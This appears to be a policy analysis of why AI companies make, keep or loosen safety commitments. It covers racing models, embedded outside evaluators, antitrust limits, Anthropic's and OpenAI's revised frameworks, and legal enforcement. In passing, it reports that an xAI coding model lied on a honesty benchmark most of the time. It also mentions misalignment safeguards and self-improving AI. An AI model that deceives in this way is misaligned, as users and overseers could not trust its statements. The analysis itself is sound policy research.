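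In Tsoy's model, one developer sells access to several competing firms, which bear the cost of accidents such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. A firm that invests in safety lowers its costs and wins sales from its competitors, so firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Rivalry has the opposite effect in the first table, where the careless developer wins the business worth 6. If that business went to the careful developer instead, the developer would commit however small the chance of a rule.

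The developer in Tsoy's model may invest too little because its fees recover only part of what a safer model is worth to its customers. If it captures half of that value through subscriptions, and 100 of its safety-training examples are worth 10 of a customer's own, then by Tsoy's formulas it does about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. The customers would gain by jointly paying for more, but each negotiates separately.

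Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, so the results apply better to chatbot failures that embarrass a company than to the misuse of models to build a weapon, where the harm falls mostly on people who are not customers.

### Racing or pacing

A disaster could also hurt the careful company. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that both lose all future profits if either causes a disaster. Each company chooses at every moment how fast to improve its AI, from a full stop to top speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate below top speed. Disaster can strike at any time while the more advanced company is ahead of safety knowledge, but not otherwise. A company's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. Development costs nothing, so the only reason to slow down is the risk of disaster.

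The companies are racing if both go at top speed, and pacing if both advance in step with safety knowledge. Suppose that a year at top speed raises a company's profits by about 10% and lowers its rival's by about 5%. Suppose also that safety knowledge advances at half of top speed and that the companies discount the future at 15% a year. The table shows the values calculated from the paper's formulas, in years of current profit. An outcome is stable if neither company gains by changing course alone.

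| Yearly risk of disaster while ahead of safety | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.3 | 8.0 | Racing |
| 4% | 7.1 | 8.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 6% | 6.3 | 8.0 | Pacing |

The thresholds are 2.5% and 5%. Between them, both companies would rather pace, but a company whose rival always races does better to race too, because slowing down gives up its lead for a short period of safety. The outcome therefore depends on what each company expects the other to do.

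Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If safety knowledge advanced at 80% of top speed, the dividing lines would fall to 1% and 2%. Restraint is harder when the rewards are larger, and the lines would rise to 10% and 20% if development affected profits four times as strongly. AI is a fast-growing business, so pacing might make commercial sense to its leaders only if they feared a very high risk. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that companies ignore the harm to everyone else, and note that counting it would make pacing easier to sustain.

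Whether companies race also depends on the starting point. If the leading company is already too far ahead of safety knowledge, the companies race because they would lose too much by waiting for that knowledge to catch up.

Companies also know more about their own unreleased models than about their rivals', so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a capability and releasing it, during which the rival cannot see it. A company can use the delay to race in secret and build a lasting lead before its rival responds. In their example, if the yearly risk is 4%, pacing survives if the delay is under about seven years. The limit falls to about 21 months at 3% and about four months at 2.6%. Below 2.5%, pacing fails even with a very short delay, and from 5% upwards there is no limit. If every yearly rate in the example were four times as high, each limit would be a quarter as long.

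Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest that an outside evaluator working inside a company could shorten the delay.

### The calls to pace in September 2026

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in September 2026 that called for slower AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed within days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Fudenberg and Koh also mention an open letter in which over 1,300 computer scientists asked the U.S. government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development.

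Amodei said Anthropic would act alone in giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops. But he said limits on the rate of progress would need coordination among the leading companies, with help from the United States and other democratic governments. He also hoped for agreements with authoritarian governments, including a speed limit on AI systems that build improved versions of themselves, but acknowledged that cooperation with China would be difficult.

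This division fits the models. Evaluators probably slow a company down only a little and may reassure its customers, so the offer can be worth making whatever rivals do. A slowdown lets rivals take business from the company, and Amodei made that step depend on others.

Altman called the evaluator proposal a "great idea" and promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. He also said that AI progress should be slower than it could be, and that this would be "well worth" the tradeoff. Although these statements aren't binding, they could still matter if the risk is in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where companies slow down only if they expect their rivals to. But a company with no intention of slowing down could have said the same things.

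Anthropic has given at least one evaluator, METR, the access it promised. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

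SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture, which is also a business partner, as its first embedded evaluator and pays for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

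OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, about two months after Altman's promise. Each receives the access its evaluation needs, which can include source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training. Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

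In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. A company may find it easier to meet the looser of two promises, especially when no one can penalise it for missing the stricter one.

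In Han and colleagues' terms, OpenAI faces only a weak sanction, damage to its reputation. They suggest using reputation to punish cheats, but this works only if critics can see what a company has done. CNA reports that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets.

It is also unclear whether the evaluators shorten the delay in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Their job is to study safety, and OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. To reassure a rival, they would have to report how capable the unreleased models are, which companies are likely to treat as secret. METR is in the best position to help because it works with both companies. If both agreed, it could perhaps confirm that neither was racing ahead, without revealing how either builds its models.

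The two companies' evaluator arrangements do not limit how fast either develops AI, and other developers complicate any such limit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that lags behind can race without adding to the risk until it catches up, but it must then slow down. An agreement among leading American companies would need some way to persuade a Chinese developer to slow down at that point. The Trump administration's wish to stay ahead of China makes such an agreement harder to reach.

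### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

The agreement that would help most in these models is also the most likely to be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their benefits. They judge most others by weighing their effects on competition. A court could see an agreement between competitors to limit the speed of AI development as a limit on output or as a safety standard, and its legality might depend on which.

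A safety motive may not do much to protect an agreement between rivals from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they defended an agreed slowdown by saying that rivalry makes AI unsafe. Agreed methods for testing models should be easier to defend, because each company could still develop as fast as it liked.

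Private claimants who win an antitrust suit can recover three times their losses, so even a small chance of losing one can deter developers from making an agreement. In the first table, an agreement to commit raises each developer's payoff by 4. A 10% chance of paying 50 in damages would lower that payoff by 5 on average, so the developers would not sign.

Antitrust risk deters some safety commitments more than others. A company that makes a safety promise on its own has made no agreement with a rival, so Anthropic's offer of evaluators carried little antitrust risk. A contract between rivals to act safely, with penalties for breach, carries much more, and so does exchanging information about unreleased models. Han and colleagues see legal contracts as a way to enforce their pledges, but do not discuss antitrust law. Ball thought certifying bodies could help pass safety information between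 developers, and an evaluator like METR could do something similar.

Amodei proposed that the government give the leading companies waivers from antitrust restrictions. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before addressing safety. Both can be right, since Altman's point holds for steps a company takes by itself, and the waivers matter for limits that companies set together.

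Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI developer Cohere, objected that a waiver would let a few powerful companies from one country set the rules. His company competes with them, but the concern is sound. A shared slowdown would also spare the leaders the cost of competing with each other, and outsiders could not easily tell how much of it served safety. The danger would be smaller if the waiver covered only named safety measures, expired after a fixed period and required a public official to attend the talks.

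Companies unsure whether an arrangement with rivals would violate antitrust law can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the arrangement. The letter does not prevent private lawsuits, but if a company cites antitrust law as an obstacle, a request for a letter would show that it has tried to resolve the problem.

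Rivals can also lobby together for a binding law, which antitrust law generally permits. If a law set the same limits for everyone, rivals would not need to agree on limits among themselves, so legal uncertainty gives developers another reason to ask for regulation. The FRONTIER Act could make safety promises easier to check, but companies would still decide how fast to develop AI.

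## Whether commitments last when the expected law changes

A company that made a safety commitment because it expected a law can be expected to loosen the commitment when the law becomes less likely. American developers faced such a change in January 2025, when the Trump administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which had required developers to share safety test results with the government. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the revocation weakened the federal baseline and reduced outside constraints on AI companies.

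A commitment can last after the expected law becomes less likely, even if that law was the reason for it, because continuing a safety programme costs less than starting one. In the baseline example, a commitment costs 10, brings a benefit of 4 and saves 20 if a rule comes, so a developer commits when the chance of a rule is above 0.3. Suppose 4 of the 10 pays for setting up the programme and 6 for running it. After spending the 4 on setup, the developer should continue as long as the chance is above (6 − 4)/20, or 0.1. A developer that committed when the chance was 0.5 would therefore continue if the chance fell to 0.2, which is too low for it to start a programme.

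Running costs can also rise as models become more capable and need stronger safeguards. If they rise from 6 to 10, the threshold for continuing goes back up to 0.3. The developer then drops the commitment at 0.2 but would have kept it at 0.5. An outsider who sees only the broken commitment can't tell how much was due to the change in the expected law and how much to the higher cost.

Companies that make commitments to stop a law from passing have less reason to keep them once the law becomes unlikely. In Lyon and Maxwell's example, campaigners don't mobilize if their chance of winning is below 0.10, so the industry doesn't need to make concessions to prevent a campaign.

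### The White House pledges of 2023

The companies meant their 2023 pledges to last until regulations replaced them. Wang and colleagues note that the pledges remained in place after the administration rescinded the order. Under a literal reading, rescinding it extended the pledges, because it pushed those regulations further away.

Their study is the most detailed record of whether the companies did what they had promised. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own published documents showed it had met. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 75.6%, and settled the rest in discussion with colleagues.

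| When the companies signed | Number | Average score | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% | OpenAI, 83.3% | Inflection, 36.7% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% | IBM, 53.3% | Several at 36.7% |
| July 2024 | 1 | 13.3% | Apple | Apple |

The average for all 16 companies was 53.3%. Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%) came closest to OpenAI. The top six scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

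Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and none got full marks. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower one is arithmetically possible with those scores. The next lowest average was 34.4%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The highest average, 92.2% for marking AI-generated audio and images, partly reflects points given automatically to companies that made no such models.

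Every company reported its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Companies kept the promise that also works as advertising and mostly neglected those that customers rarely see. The baseline model predicts this for firms that get a large benefit, B, from some practices and almost none from others.

The scores still don't show why companies kept or neglected a promise. A developer could have scored 80% because it expected a law, wanted to reassure customers or cared about safety. A company may also have protected its weights well and published nothing, since only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. No company was scored before the pledge, so some may have earned points for things they were already doing. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories scored higher because the commitments already suited their business.

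The study also can't test the effect of the revocation, because it covers only documents published by 31 December 2024. Repeating it with later documents would help test this. If companies had been acting on an expected law, their scores for sharing information with officials should have fallen most, while their scores for capability reports should have fallen little, if at all.

Some companies made new commitments soon after the revocation. Five, including xAI, published safety frameworks around the Paris summit in February 2025, when a federal law looked less likely than it had a year earlier. They may have been acting on their 2024 Seoul promises. xAI's draft was mostly placeholders, and the fuller version came six months after its deadline, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for The Midas Project, a watchdog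 group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

Google, by contrast, removed its promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It had made the promise in 2018 after employee protests, and Wildeford reports that the company cited competition and a complex geopolitical landscape when it dropped the promise. An expected AI law had little to do with either decision.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates voluntary commitments in general more harshly, as failing on four of its six criteria and strained on the other two. It also states that developers have invested more in safety than any law required. The paper attributes the decline mainly to competition, because a developer that spends less on safety can undercut the others. It treats the revocation as a contributing cause because it removed one outside check on competitive pressure.

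### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case of a company loosening a commitment while citing politics. Published in September 2023, it was the first safety framework of its kind. It committed Anthropic not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe until the company had measures to keep the risk acceptable, which implied pausing if necessary.

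This pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to an escape clause in a footnote. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened it, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation.

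Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards, subject to the escape clause | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all leading competitors have strong safeguards that it does not yet match |
| Security against theft by states | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
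| Next threshold for automated AI research | A model that could do the job of an entry-level researcher | A model that could compress two years of AI progress into one |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | The same, plus a report on overall risk every three to six months and a list of non-binding goals |

Anthropic kept its existing protections, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do.

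Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others that the danger was real. It also cited "an anti-regulatory political climate". Some of the safeguards for more capable models were also too difficult for one company alone. For example, RAND, a research institute, considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably need government help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mainly argues that a careful developer that paused alone would let the least careful ones set the pace.

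The original policy was partly an attempt to bring about a law. Anthropic hoped that its example would spread to other companies and inform legislation, and that by the time the most demanding safeguards were due, governments would be helping to coordinate them. The prisoner's dilemma between two developers shows how this plan depends on politics. Each gets 4 if a law binds both of them and 0 if neither commits, while a developer that commits alone gets −2. Let q be the chance of such a law without the pledge, and d the amount by which the pledge raises that chance. Keeping the pledge is worth 4(q + d) − 2(1 − q − d), and dropping it is worth 4q, so the developer should keep it when

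q + 3d > 1.

If a law already has a 70% chance of passing, the pledge is worth keeping if it raises that chance by more than 10 percentage points. At 40%, it has to raise it by more than 20. A hostile political climate lowers the law's existing chance (q) and probably also the amount the pledge adds (d), since legislators who don't want a law are less likely to follow a company's example.

The details of the change partly support this explanation. Laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice all call for developers to publish safety frameworks, but none makes rivals pause whenever Anthropic would have. Anthropic likewise now promises more reporting and less pausing. Williams and Freund say the new risk reports contain roughly what developers are already expected to tell officials under SB 53 and the EU code, so they add little to the company's costs.

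Rising costs and competition explain Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge better than the revocation does. Anthropic introduced its stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, four months after the revocation, and found their cost reasonable. It dropped the pledge nine months later, as the need for more expensive safeguards approached. The political climate mattered mainly because it removed the hope that a law would impose the same costs on rivals.

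Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave another reason. The old policy made it burdensome to admit that a model had passed a threshold, which created pressure to declare that it had not. He said he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

Critics disagree about how bad the change was. Gallagher sees it as confirming a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Williams and Freund were unhappy at first but later saw it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option because using the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

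They still objected that Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was binding, and that other developers might now weaken their own frameworks without adding any reporting in return. They also argued that if the problem really is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation. The last objection is the strongest, because a company that blames its retreat on the lack of a law can be expected to work for one.

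Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. In September, while Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act's audit requirements, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. This fits the prediction in reverse, since the promise covers something a likely law would require, but the summer's hacking incidents also gave Anthropic other reasons to make it.

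### A disputed threshold at OpenAI

OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in the same month as Anthropic's new policy, was about what an existing promise meant. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. As Gallagher reads OpenAI's safety framework, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI says it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it concedes that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

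OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were meant to apply only if a model could also work independently over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Steven Adler and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was clear. No independent body could settle the question before the release.

OpenAI kept the text of its framework and disputed what it meant. Anthropic rewrote its text and explained why, which gives outsiders more to criticise but lets them know what the company now promises. Readers of OpenAI's framework can't be sure which safeguards the next "High" rating will trigger.

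A weaker prospect of regulation does not explain OpenAI's conduct well, because SB 53 had taken effect only weeks earlier and made it more expensive to break a published framework. That gives a company a new reason to insist that its framework's wording was ambiguous.

### What can hold a firm to its word

Consumer-protection law already covers some public promises, even without a statute on AI. The Federal Trade Commission can act against any material misleading claim about a consumer product. It doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive or that anyone was deceived, according to *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022). Every state also has a statute against deceptive practices, so a company could still face a case if federal officials lost interest.

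In September 2026 an official confirmed the commission's investigation of leading AI companies. If the investigation extends to safety promises, it could show whether officials regard a published framework as a claim about a product. A promise to test a chatbot before release fits that description fairly easily, but a promise to guard model weights against foreign spies may not, since few customers choose a chatbot for the security of its weights.

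Deception law is also better suited to cases where a company quietly breaks a pledge than to cases where it openly drops one, because a company that announces the change is not misleading anyone about its present policy. Officials could still argue that the original pledge misled customers who relied on it. In Anthropic's case, they could cite the widespread belief that the pause pledge was binding, and the company could point to the escape clause in response.

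Under tort law, courts compare a company's care with the usual practice of its industry, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats the White House pledges as one source of that practice. It concludes that accepted practice for developers of frontier models includes documenting safety tests throughout development and having a plan to halt unacceptably risky systems. An injured person could therefore cite the industry's promises in a lawsuit against a company that ignored them.

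The comparison becomes less demanding if many companies retreat together. Now that four leading developers have weakened or dropped their unilateral pause pledges, a defendant could argue that halting alone is no longer normal practice. But courts don't have to accept an industry's usual practice as sufficient. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held a tugboat company liable for not having working radios on its boats, although few companies supplied them.

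Ball adds that tort law varies considerably by state and that its application to AI will develop piecemeal unless legislators step in. Courts also consider a broken promise only after someone has been harmed, which is late for a pledge meant to prevent catastrophes.

State laws such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act enforce commitments most directly, because they require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But when Gallagher wrote in the spring of 2026, Anthropic's yearly revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion, so SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million equaled about half an hour of revenue. A company can also avoid a violation by openly weakening its framework first.

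The table shows how the three kinds of law would probably apply to a developer that is subject to SB 53.

| What the developer does | Deception law | Tort law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quietly breaks a precise promise | Exposed if the promise misled customers | Evidence of carelessness if someone is harmed | A violation |
| Openly rewrites the promise | Little exposure | May help to lower the industry's standard | Allowed, with a published justification |
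| Makes only a vague promise | Little exposure | Gives a court little to compare its conduct with | Hard to violate |

### Why firms choose vague words

All three kinds of law give companies a reason to avoid precise promises. Suppose a detailed safety commitment brings a developer a benefit of 4, a vague one brings 3, and the developer has a 10% chance of breaking the detailed one by accident. If a breach causes a loss of only 5, from embarrassment, the detailed commitment is worth 3.5 on average and the developer chooses it. If lawsuits and investigations raise the loss to 20, the detailed commitment is worth 2 and the developer chooses the vague one. Enforcement that raises the loss above 10 therefore leads the developer to make a vaguer promise.

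Advertising law also gives firms a reason to be vague. *Artificial Influence* (2023) notes that the Federal Trade Commission does not evaluate "puffery", such as a claim to be the best product ever. A developer that calls its safety work industry-leading therefore takes less legal risk than one that makes a numerical claim about it.

xAI did give a number. Its framework of August 2025 said that the company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher could show the contradiction because the promise contained a figure, and if the framework had spoken only of acceptable honesty, she would have had little to point to. SB 53 was not yet in force, so xAI faced only criticism.

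Anthropic appears to have separated its promises by legal risk. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and kept the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. According to Gallagher, the compliance framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic confirms the division in its policy, explaining that it handles legal requirements in separate documents so that the policy can concentrate on catastrophic risks. That purpose is reasonable, but the duty to follow a published framework may now apply only to the less detailed compliance framework. Any careful lawyer would probably have advised the same arrangement, so it is weak evidence of how seriously Anthropic takes safety.

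The White House pledges were vague even without legal pressure. One commits companies to "protecting children", and Wang and colleagues scored Meta as meeting this pledge because it worked with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. They recommend that future pledges state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also recommend that pledges fit each company's role in the industry and let the public check the results. Companies would probably accept such terms more readily if penalties were small for accidental breaches and large for concealed ones.

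Gallagher wants someone other than the companies to write the standards. She suggests an arrangement like the one for American accounting rules, which a nonprofit board of experts writes under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would then lose most of their incentive to use vague wording, since they could not choose their own terms. She also reports that Ball, who doubts that regulators can keep up with the technology, sees SB 53's lack of detailed rules as a possible strength. An expert board would partly address his concern because it could update its rules without new legislation, but it would still depend heavily on the companies for technical knowledge.

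### Who agrees to be checked

Outside checks are the usual remedy for vague or broken promises, but most AI schemes let companies choose whether to accept them. *License to Cheat* (Gino, Krupka and Weber, 2012) studied a similar choice in the laboratory.

The researchers recruited 276 people at Carnegie Mellon University in groups of six. Each participant had four minutes to search 20 grids of numbers for pairs that added up to 10, and then reported how many grids they had solved. Each score was compared with another participant's, chosen at random. The higher scorer received $6 and the lower $3, so anyone who exaggerated could take money from someone else. In one condition the experimenter checked every score, and in another nobody checked any. In the other four, participants decided before the task whether the experimenter would check their score. Some made this choice privately and others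 in front of the group, either all at once or one after another.

| Condition | Share who accepted checking | Average reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone checked | Not a choice | 5.40 |
| Nobody checked | Not a choice | 9.07 |
| Participants chose, all versions | 42% | 12.20 |
| Choice made in private | 31.5% | 13.57 |
| Choice made in public | 52.7% | 10.82 |

Voluntary checking produced more exaggeration than no checking, although 42% of participants accepted it. Those who accepted reported 8.43 on average, compared with 5.40 when checking was compulsory, probably because better performers were more willing to be checked. Those who refused reported 14.94.

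Self-selection alone does not explain the high scores among those who refused checking. If the people who accepted checking would have reported about 8.43 anyway, those who refused would have needed to average only about 9.5 for the overall average to match the unchecked condition's 9.07. They averaged more than 5 points above that 9.5. Gino and colleagues conclude that choosing not to be checked gave people a "license to cheat".

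Participants also followed one another's choices. When the first person to choose in public accepted checking, later participants in that group accepted 80% of the time, compared with 32% when the first person refused. These figures come from only nine groups.

Harvard has since found that Gino committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. The experiment therefore needs an independent replication before anyone relies on it.

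Parts of it resemble the AI industry. Developers compete for a prize, know their own weaknesses better than outsiders do, and can often choose how closely others examine them. The effect of the first choice also resembles what happened after Anthropic published its policy in 2023, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. If companies are as quick to copy weaker commitments, Williams and Freund are right to worry about what others will do after version 3.0.

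The "license to cheat" is less likely to carry over to AI developers. A participant who refused checking could report any score without consequences, while a developer that refuses an auditor still faces journalists, former employees and possible lawsuits. The checking in the experiment was also complete, whereas a company that publishes a framework mostly judges its own compliance. The nearest equivalent to the experiment's checking is an outside evaluator with broad access, which developers have only begun to accept.

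Participants also could not withdraw. They chose once, a few minutes before the task, and the experimenter then checked every score they had agreed to have checked. An AI developer, by contrast, can accept an evaluator while a law seems likely and let the contract lapse when it no longer does. An experiment closer to the developer's situation would run for several rounds, let participants withdraw consent between them, and vary the announced chance that checking would become compulsory.
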